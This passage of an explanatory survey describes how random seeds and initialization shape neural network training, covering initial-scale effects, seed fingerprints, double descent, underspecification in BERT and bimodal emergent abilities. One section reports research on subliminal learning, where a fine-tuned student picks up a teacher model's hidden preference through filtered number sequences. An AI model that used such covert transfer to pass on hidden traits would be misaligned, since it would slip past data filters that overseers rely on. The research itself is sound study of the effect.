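
Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied how long the overall scale of the initial weights continues to affect the result. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales, with ten seeds for each, and measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

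With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. All these networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap in test accuracy essentially unchanged. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. SGD with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights could remove it. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe reduced the gap to 0.0 points and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

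The earlier example with one weight per layer and a loss of ½(ab − 1)² helps to explain this. Training conserves a² − b² only when the steps are infinitely small. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies it by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

If the learning rate η is 0.001 and ab is 0, the difference shrinks by one part in a million per step. A learning rate ten times as high makes it shrink 100 times as fast. Once ab is close to 1, further training barely reduces the difference. Adding a penalty of ½λ(a² + b²) shrinks it by a further fraction of about 2ηλ per step, even when the error is zero.

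Das and colleagues therefore measure time as T, the sum of the learning rates over all steps multiplied by λ. In the two-weight example, the fraction of a² − b² that remains is about e^(−2T). In one set of ResNets, a penalty with T = 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while one with T = 4.7 left less than 1 point. For these values of T, the formula gives remaining fractions of 15% and 0.008%, but it is only a rough guide to the ResNets because its derivation does not cover deep nonlinear networks.

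These results fit well with those on small changes:

| Change to training | Two nearly identical copies | Effect of the initial scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or longer warm-up | Stay closer together | Lasts longer |
| Larger batches | Stay closer together | Lasts longer |
| Adam instead of SGD | Separate more easily | Mostly disappears |
| Weight decay | Separate more easily | Disappears sooner |

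The settings that remove the effect of the initial scale also make a run more sensitive to small changes. Both can happen because the two columns measure different things. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds, so their gap can be zero even if every seed leads to a different solution with the same accuracy. Their study shows how training removes the influence of the initial scale, but it doesn't show that training removes the influence of the seed.

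### Fingerprints of the seed

Some traces of the seed survive training. For *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), Li, Tong and colleagues fed random sequences of tokens (words and pieces of words) to untrained transformers. Certain tokens were ranked most likely to come next far more often than expected by chance. In a model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token ranked first for up to 10% of sequences, and with another seed it was a different token.

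They trace this to two parts of the architecture. A ReLU unit never gives a negative output, so its outputs for unrelated inputs have a positive average in common. In a layer of such units with random weights, this shared part makes up 1/π, or about 32%, of the squared length of each output vector. Attention then averages over the positions in the text, almost equally in an untrained network. Averaging T positions preserves the shared part but divides the squared length of the rest by T, so the cosine similarity between two unrelated sequences becomes

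(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T/(T + π − 1)

For 128 positions this is 0.98. Nearly every sequence ends up pointing in the same direction, which depends on the random weights, and the tokens closest to that direction win. (Real transformers usually use smoother units than ReLU, but these have a similar asymmetry.)

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, turned these biases into a test of a model's origin. They feed the same random inputs to two models, find the outputs that both models favor least, and check whether those outputs rise and fall together across the inputs. They applied the test to four models that started from different initial weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. Each trained model matched its own initial weights, and none of the cross-seed comparisons gave a match.

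The surviving trace is very weak, with an average correlation of only about 0.006 between the token preferences of a trained model and those of its untrained version. The test can detect it because it combines thousands of inputs. This result does not show that the seed affects anything a user would notice. Li and colleagues also matched models to LLaMA-2-7B after up to 500 billion tokens of further training. Those models all started from the finished LLaMA-2-7B, so the match could reflect its pretraining instead of its seed.

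The seed also affects generated text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers could tell apart text from models that differed only in their initial weights or only in their data order. The models became more alike as training on the same data continued toward a trillion tokens.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a more surprising consequence of shared initial weights, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found no such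 transfer between models with independent initial weights.

They also offered a theoretical explanation. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this movement with δ is

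η δᵀJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative, whatever the inputs are. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. If δ came from a gradient step that strengthened some trait, the student's small step will tend to strengthen it as well. A student that starts from unrelated weights has no such guarantee, because Jδ no longer describes the difference in outputs.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for handwritten digits. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learned to match only three extra outputs of the teacher, none of which represented a digit, yet it recognized more than 50% of test digits. The theory covers a single step, but in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that matching the extra outputs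 kept pushing the student slightly toward better digit recognition throughout training.

Whether a shared start is necessary is now in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because teacher and student must have the same internal links between a preference and the numbers it affects. *Beyond Owls* (2026) again found no transfer between different base models. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some in every combination they tested. They counted a success when the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the share of successful runs and, among those, the median increase in that probability:

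| Teacher and student share | Pythia models | OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Shared initial weights clearly helped transfer in Pythia, but not in OLMo. In both families, the largest effect by far occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, so most of what helps a student learn from its teacher seems to develop during pretraining. Transfer between copies of the same Pythia checkpoint was also weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later, even though the copies always shared initial weights.

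Part of the signal does not depend on shared weights. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. They also found that a set of published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had not used different seeds to initialize them, so they had to retrain two models for the comparison.

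The effect depends on the details of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions that had preceded each training example. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find one in Pythia.

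### Late changes of solution

A network can also change to a very different solution late in training, as happens in grokking. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the circuit for modular addition grew gradually while test accuracy was still low, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorized answers. The seed still influenced the solution after this kind of change in Chughtai and colleagues' permutation networks.

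Generalizing strategies can disappear too. A transformer can label a new item by copying from labeled examples in its input (in-context learning) or by recalling a label stored in its weights (in-weights learning). *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes training in which the input always contained a relevant example, so in-context learning was enough to solve the task. In-context learning emerged, but in-weights learning slowly replaced it while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability had looked permanent.

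Models trained on ordinary text can lose an ability they learned earlier in training. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether BERT-style models could infer a word's part of speech from its context. One form of this ability, which also works for entirely new words, fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while another form declined much more slowly.

The old and new strategies may not be entirely separate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the final strategy was a hybrid that recalls stored labels but also depends on the context. The hybrid shared parts of its circuits with in-context learning, and in their setup in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. Finding one of these shared parts in a network therefore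 doesn't show which strategy the network is using.

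## What do double and multiple descent show about chance in training?

In grokking, test error falls long after a network has fitted its training data. Test error can also change unexpectedly as researchers train networks with more and more weights. It often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin and colleagues introduced it to modern machine learning in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades further, to work by Opper.

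The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit every training example. In simulations of two simple models, *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) finds the peak where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. A network with K outputs must match K numbers per example, so *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) puts the threshold near Kn weights for n examples and squared error.

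### Why the error peaks

A model that can only just fit the data has to fit the errors in the data too, even if this changes its weights a lot. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and the only training example has the input 0.05 and the label 0.15, which is 0.1 too high. A model with one weight can fit this label only with a weight of 3, so an error of 0.1 in the label causes an error of 2 in the weight.

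If we add a second input feature that has the value 1 for this example, many pairs of weights fit the label, and the smallest pair is about (0.0075, 0.15). The mistake in the label now moves the weights by only about 0.1, because a small weight on the larger feature is enough to fit it. But the model has almost stopped using the first feature, which is the one that matters.

Linear regression shows the whole curve. Take n examples and d independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and use the smallest-norm solution whenever several fit. Label noise with variance 1 then adds an average test error of

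d/(n − d − 1) if d < n − 1

n/(d − n − 1) if d > n + 1

and the average is infinite in between. Gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution if it starts from zero. If it starts from random weights with variance s² instead, some of that randomness survives, as in the two-weight example, and predictions vary across seeds by s²(d − n). With 100 examples and s² = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Weights | Error from label noise | Variance across seeds |
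|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.002 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.9 |

Below the threshold there is one best solution, and every seed leads to it. Above the threshold, the starting weights and the implicit bias of gradient descent determine which exact fit training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the second descent depends on that fit being a good one. If the starting weights had ten times the variance, the seed would add 9 to the error of the model with 1,000 weights, making it much worse than the model with 200.

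A suitable penalty on large weights flattens the peak by keeping the weights from growing without limit. Early stopping can also remove the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete theory for deep networks.

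### Splitting the error into parts

In linear regression, the seed's effect grows steadily beyond the threshold, but in a network with a hidden layer it can have its own peak. Two studies from 2020 showed this for the random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while the second layer trains. The seed therefore determines which features the second layer can use. The model approximates "lazy" training, in which a network's weights barely move from their initial values.

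d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, divided the test error into four parts:

1. Hold the training inputs and initial weights fixed, and redraw the label noise. The variance of the predictions is the share due to noise.
2. Average the predictions over the noise, hold the inputs fixed, and redraw the initial weights. The variance is now the share due to initialization.
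3. Average over the noise and the initial weights, and redraw the training inputs. This gives the share due to sampling.
4. Average over everything. The squared error that remains is the bias.

Without regularization, the noise and initialization shares both grow without limit as the number of features approaches the number of examples. The sampling share and the bias stay finite, and they are constant once features outnumber examples. The second descent in this model therefore comes entirely from the noise and initialization shares. In very wide networks, the initialization share shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

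The initialization share peaks even if every label is correct, because random nonlinear features can't exactly reproduce this model's linear target. The part they miss acts like noise and depends on which features the seed produces. At the threshold the network overfits this part, while a wider network averages it out over more features.

Averaging the outputs of several networks has a similar effect. Averaging ten networks that differ only in their initial weights reduces the variance due to initialization to a tenth, because the variance of an average of K independent quantities is 1/K of the variance of one. With infinitely many networks, the peak disappears and the error is flat beyond the threshold. d'Ascoli and colleagues checked this with 20 five-layer networks on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. The averaged network's error became roughly flat when they kept training close to lazy,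 but it dipped near the threshold and rose beyond it when the weights could move further. The theory is therefore less accurate for networks that learn their own features.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, objected that the size of each share depends on the order of the steps. A small example shows the problem. Suppose two seeds and two training sets give these predictions for one new input:

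| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | −1 |
| Seed B | −1 | 1 |

The variance of the four predictions is 1, and all of it comes from the combination of seed and training set. Averaging over the seeds gives 0 for either training set, so the data alone explain none of the variance, and someone who subtracts the data's share first will attribute all of it to the seed. Averaging over the training sets also gives 0 for either seed, so someone who subtracts the seed's share first will attribute all of it to the data.

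Adlam and Pennington therefore gave the combination its own term:

V = V_P + V_D + V_PD

where V_P is the variance that the initial weights explain alone, V_D is the variance that the data explain alone, and V_PD is what they explain only together. In the random feature model, they proved that V_PD is the only term that becomes infinite at the threshold. Label noise makes it larger but isn't necessary for it.

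This also explains why averaging over either seeds or training sets removes the peak. In the example, averaging the predictions of seeds A and B gives 0 on either training set, and so does averaging one seed's predictions over both sets. Averaging over k_P seeds and k_D independent training sets reduces the interaction term to V_PD/(k_P k_D).

The two studies agree on the mathematics. The initialization share, as d'Ascoli and colleagues define it, includes the initial weights' own term and their interaction with the training inputs. A seed sweep measures something close to this share, because it normally uses one dataset. Near the threshold, a sweep would find large differences between seeds, but the same seeds could differ in other ways if trained on a new sample of data.

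### More than two descents

Adlam and Pennington's *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) describes a test-error curve with two peaks, known as triple descent. The paper analyzes a linear approximation to a two-layer network near its initial weights, in which both layers contribute features. Each layer can produce a peak when it has about as many weights as there are examples. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the first layer reaches this point at a width of 100 and the second at a width of 10,000.

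Two peaks in test error can also appear as the number of training examples grows and the network stays the same size. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) reports one peak where the number of examples equals the number of inputs to the network, and another where it equals the number of weights. Label noise alone causes the first peak, which is visible only when the noise is very strong. The initial weights contribute to the second. Averaging over seeds suppressed the second peak but not the first, so a peak in test error does not by itself show that the seed matters.

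Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, proved that a curve can have any number of peaks. They studied linear regression and added one feature at a time. Beyond the threshold (strictly, from eight features past it), they could make the error rise or fall at each step by choosing how the new feature varies:

- A Gaussian feature with a suitable variance lowers the error, because it helps to absorb label noise.
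- A feature whose values cluster around three points, −μ, 0 and μ, can raise the error by any amount. By chance, it may be near 0 in every training example and near μ in a new one. A mistake in its weight then costs little in training and a great deal in testing.

Chen and colleagues use the single smallest-norm solution for each training set, so these peaks involve no random seed, and the error varies only because the data vary. Even the order in which they add the features changes the curve. They note that such complicated curves are rare in practice and conclude that the curves researchers see depend on how typical data interact with the biases of the learning algorithm.

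### Descents over training time

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single run. This is called epoch-wise double descent, an epoch being one pass through the training data. One explanation is that a network learns different features at different speeds, or that its layers train at different speeds, so several curves of falling and rising error overlap. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) cites evidence that giving each layer its own learning rate can reduce the effect.

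Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, examined the internals of networks during epoch-wise double descent. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 30% of the images. The largest network learned the correctly labeled images in the first 100 epochs, then fitted the wrong labels while its test loss rose. After about 7,000 epochs, the test loss began to fall again, even though the network still fitted the wrong labels.

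They compared the average activations for correctly and wrongly labeled images of the same class, such as frogs. In the later layers, the two averages moved apart during training, which would let a network memorize a wrong label and still classify other frogs correctly. But the medium-sized network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent, so separation alone does not explain the second descent.

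Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, found many more descents in a single run. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They continued for 1,000 epochs, far longer than necessary, and tested the network's stability after each epoch. The test let the network read a review and then run for 1,100 more steps without input, once normally and once with a tiny random change to its activity. They used three measures:

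- The distance between the two final states. In an ordered network it shrinks to almost nothing, while in a chaotic one the states stay apart.
- The spread of final states across 500 reviews. An ordered network settles into one or a few states whatever it has read, and a chaotic one scatters.
- The Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which small differences grow. It is negative in ordered networks and positive in chaotic ones.

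Chaos here is a property of the activity inside one network with fixed weights, unlike the "butterfly effect" of Kwok and colleagues.

In the main run, test loss was lowest at epoch 114, when the network first became chaotic. From about epoch 500, the loss rose slowly and then dropped within a single epoch eight times. Most drops came as the network switched from chaos back to order, but at one, near epoch 650, none of the measures changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that the weights keep growing because nothing penalizes large ones, and that this growth moves the network through alternating ordered and chaotic ranges. Simple equations with one growing parameter behave this way, but the researchers call the explanation only plausible for an LSTM.

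They then repeated two settings ten times each on Yelp reviews, changing only the seed. They counted a descent when test loss dropped by at least 1 in a single epoch after rising for 20 epochs.

| Learning rate | Hidden units | Descents per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100 | 12 to 18 (average 15.8) |
| 0.0003 | 60 | 0 in every run |

Across these two settings, the hyperparameters determined whether repeated descents occurred, and the seed affected only how many there were. Wei and colleagues changed the learning rate and network size together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They also chose settings with clear outcomes. They say intermediate settings can give more mixed results, so the seed might matter more there.

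All of these runs used Adam. With plain SGD, test loss sometimes jumped to a new level and stayed there as the Lyapunov exponent changed sign, but it did not cycle repeatedly. Wei and colleagues think SGD moves the weights too slowly to cross many ordered and chaotic ranges in the time available.

These large swings in loss had little effect on accuracy. Much of the change came from reviews that the network already got wrong, where the loss depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answer. A descent therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has found a better way to classify reviews.

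### Do the representations differ as well?

Most of this research measures error, which cannot show whether two networks have different features. Kubo and colleagues examined activations, but they compared groups of images within a network rather than networks trained from different seeds.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on datasets of different sizes. The networks stored individual data points when they had few examples and general features when they had many. In both cases they used superposition, which means packing more items into a layer than it has neurons. The researchers saw double descent as the networks moved from storing data points to storing features, so the peak in the error curve can mark a change in what a network represents.

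Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared seeds directly. At each width they trained ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, using fully connected networks for handwritten digits and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They then measured how well one network's hidden representation predicted another's:

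1. For each of 2,000 test images, find the image with the most similar activations in network A.
2. Rank all the other images by their similarity to the first one in network B, and look up the position of A's choice.
3. Average these positions and scale the result, so that 0 means the networks agree on nearest neighbors and 1 means they are unrelated.

The score ignores rotations and overall scale. With noisy labels, it followed the same double descent as test error. Hidden representations from different seeds became less similar as the networks began to overfit, and more similar again as the networks became wider. For digits with clean labels, the peaks in the score and in test error almost vanished. So in these small image classifiers, the seed has an unusually large effect on the hidden representation at about the size where test error peaks.

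In the widest networks, the hidden representations agreed almost perfectly between seeds, even with noisy labels. But with noisy labels, the final scores for the ten classes still differed between seeds, although every network had trained on the same wrong labels. Whether two wide networks count as alike can therefore depend on which layer a researcher compares.

The agreement between hidden layers is also weaker evidence of shared learning than it looks. Umar and colleagues found that, in wide networks for digits, a representation trained on correct labels and one made of untrained random features also predicted each other well. Any two sufficiently wide layers of random features agree without having learned anything, because the differences between individual units average out and both layers place the same images close together.

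## Do runs with equal test scores behave alike on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers usually draw the test set from the same source as the training data, so a good test score is weak evidence of how a model handles other kinds of input. In the two-weight network, solutions that agreed on the training example gave different answers for (1, 0). McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same problem in a real language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

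On MNLI, the standard test for this task, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 runs on pairs where that assumption is wrong, so the right answer is always that the second sentence does not follow. Guessing would give 50%.

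| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
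| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every run failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so the seed affected results on only some kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many equally attractive minima, and that runs would vary even more if someone repeated the pretraining too.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general problem underspecification. Training is underspecified when it can produce many solutions that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Sellam and colleagues (2022) published the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT pretrained from different seeds, which let others study the effect of pretraining. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear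 Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, cite the MultiBERTs as a case where runs differed more on tests of social bias than on ordinary test sets.

### Basins and shortcuts

Juneja and colleagues checked whether McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs had ended in different basins. The loss barrier was not quite the right measure, because it compares the highest loss on the straight line only with the two ends. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier is zero, yet the loss rises by 0.2 between the second point and the third. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

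CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max B(θ_s, θ_t)

where θ_s and θ_t can be any two points on the line from θ_A to θ_B, and B is the barrier between them. In the example it is 0.2. They used it as follows:

1. For each pair of runs, measure the loss at every tenth of the way along the line, on 512 examples from the MNLI test.
2. Compute the convexity gap and treat it as the distance between the two runs.
3. Divide the runs into two clusters, so that distances are small within a cluster and large between clusters.
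4. Compare the clusters' scores on HANS, which played no part in the clustering.

The smaller cluster contained twelve runs. They averaged 10% accuracy on the pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut, compared with 30% for the larger cluster, and the best of the twelve reached about 16%. These runs treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

The runs in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax, but they also relied on a shortcut. They tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. For example, they often labeled "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying that the artist slept. The runs in the smaller cluster made this mistake less often. Juneja and colleagues think this is because those runs had failed to learn syntax, not because they had learned it better.

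Reordered neurons probably don't explain the gap between the clusters. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, and when Juneja and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' alignment methods to look for a better order of neurons, they found none better than the existing one.

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the runs in the smaller cluster simply needed more training. They used a second task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where they also found two clusters. As fine-tuning continued, runs near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, which also generalized better. Runs near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center, and their strategy was already visible well before the end of training.

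The clusters also differed on the standard test, so they may partly reflect the general quality of the runs. Average MNLI accuracy was 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one. This gap is tiny, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, compared with 1.9 times for the gap on HANS. On the Quora task, the standard test separated the clusters more cleanly than the unfamiliar questions did. Juneja and colleagues reply that individual runs from the two clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, but they accept that a better description of the difference may exist.

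The match between basin and strategy was also gradual, since runs near the boundary behaved somewhat like the other cluster. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it calls dividing the runs by HANS score and by connectivity "essentially equivalent". The two basins also depend on the pretrained model and how it is fine-tuned, not just on the task. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. The clusters in BERT mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the rest.

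### What a missing straight path implies

Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the label, and tried to turn this kind of observation into a general rule. They proved one part of it, that if a network has enough spare weights, a continuous path of low loss joins any two solutions, even if they rely on different mechanisms.

Lubana and colleagues also conjecture that a missing straight path implies different mechanisms. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their evidence for larger networks is experimental. The reverse is false, as they acknowledge and as the two-weight network showed.

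In one set of experiments, researchers trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss path usually connected the network to its earlier version, and the network still relied on the box when it reappeared. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the two versions, and the network stopped relying on the box.

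They then designed a training objective that deliberately creates a barrier between the network and its earlier version. It also makes the network's representations of images with and without boxes more alike. These were the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had boxes:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
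| Box in the position for the right label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, picture of something else | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, accuracy is near 10%, as we would expect from a network that ignores the box. Fine-tuning across a barrier worked, but both parts of the objective were important, so the barrier alone does not explain the success. These networks also differed because of their training data and fine-tuning, not their seeds. The clusters in BERT are closer to a test of what the conjecture implies for seeds, although nobody knew the mechanisms of those models in advance.

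### When the data fit two rules

Synthetic data make the effect of the seed easier to see, because researchers can ensure that two different rules fit every training example. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right question, because they are the same word. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary works. Moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the training questions, so a network could use either and score 100% on the standard test. On unfamiliar sentences like the second example, a network that moves the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that moves the first scores 0%.

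The networks were also trained to copy statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", the networks failed to learn the correct rule with all 50 seeds. When all of them had one, the networks learned the rule with most seeds. The outcome depended much more on the seed when simple and complex statements were mixed.

Some runs never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept swinging up and down, while their accuracy on the standard test stayed perfect. The runs that did settle ended at either 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar sentences. Two clusters therefore became clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. A score of 60% could come from a network whose accuracy was still swinging when training stopped.

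More varied data can make runs less consistent before making them more consistent. When the complex statements had fewer than five sentence structures, networks memorized the structures and training was stable. With about 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and seeds disagreed. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the correct rule.

The rule a network learns can depend on its number of layers and other hyperparameters as well as on the random seed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using 18 combinations of hyperparameters with 15 seeds each. Two rules fit the training data. A network could check that a string had as many opening as closing parentheses, or that they were properly nested. The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers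 in the wrong order. All the networks scored at least 99% on the standard test. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the other hyperparameters.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay formed a third cluster. They classified unfamiliar strings by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string in their training data.

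### Abilities that only some seeds learn

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when language models reach a certain size. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed that differences between seeds can also produce such jumps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

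As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Anyone who trained one network of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

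They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When 5% of the mixture was questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or more, where guessing would give 25%. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every run scored about 25% or higher. The training loss showed no such split.

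This experiment is a limited substitute for repeating the pretraining, because most of the model's weights started out the same in every run. The runs in the lower cluster failed mainly because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so their lower scores may not reflect weaker subject knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also studied the question-forming task, again with 80 seeds. In six-layer networks, most runs scored 100% on the unfamiliar sentences and some scored 0%, and a statistical test confirmed that the distribution of scores had more than one peak. They trained the networks for twice as long as Qin and colleagues had, which may have given more runs time to settle.

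### What an average can hide

If scores form a single cluster, the average and standard deviation describe them well, and the next run will probably land near the average. Even then, part of the spread may come from the test set. Two equally good networks make mistakes on different examples, so on a small test one may score higher by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error was 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 points reflected real differences in quality. Picking the best 15% of its runs on one set of examples improved accuracy on another by 0.09 points. For the larger model, an estimated 2.08 of the 2.24 points reflected real differences.

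If the scores form two clusters, the average may be far from every run's score. For example, if 60 of 100 runs score 90% and the other 40 score 10%, the average is 58%. If a change to the training data then raises the average to 66%, every run might have improved by 8 points, or 10 runs might have moved from the lower cluster to the upper one while the rest stayed the same. Only in the second case would the change have made the ability more likely to appear.

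Zhao and colleagues report the share of successful runs separately from the average score of those runs. In a counting task, they found that average accuracy across all runs could fall as networks grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs did not get worse.

A small sweep can miss a cluster. The smaller cluster in the BERT study held 12 of 100 runs. If each new run had a 12% chance of joining it, the chance of missing it would be 68% with three runs and 28% with ten. It would take 24 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one member. A narrow range across three or five seeds therefore does not rule out a second cluster.

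### Sweeps of language-model pretraining

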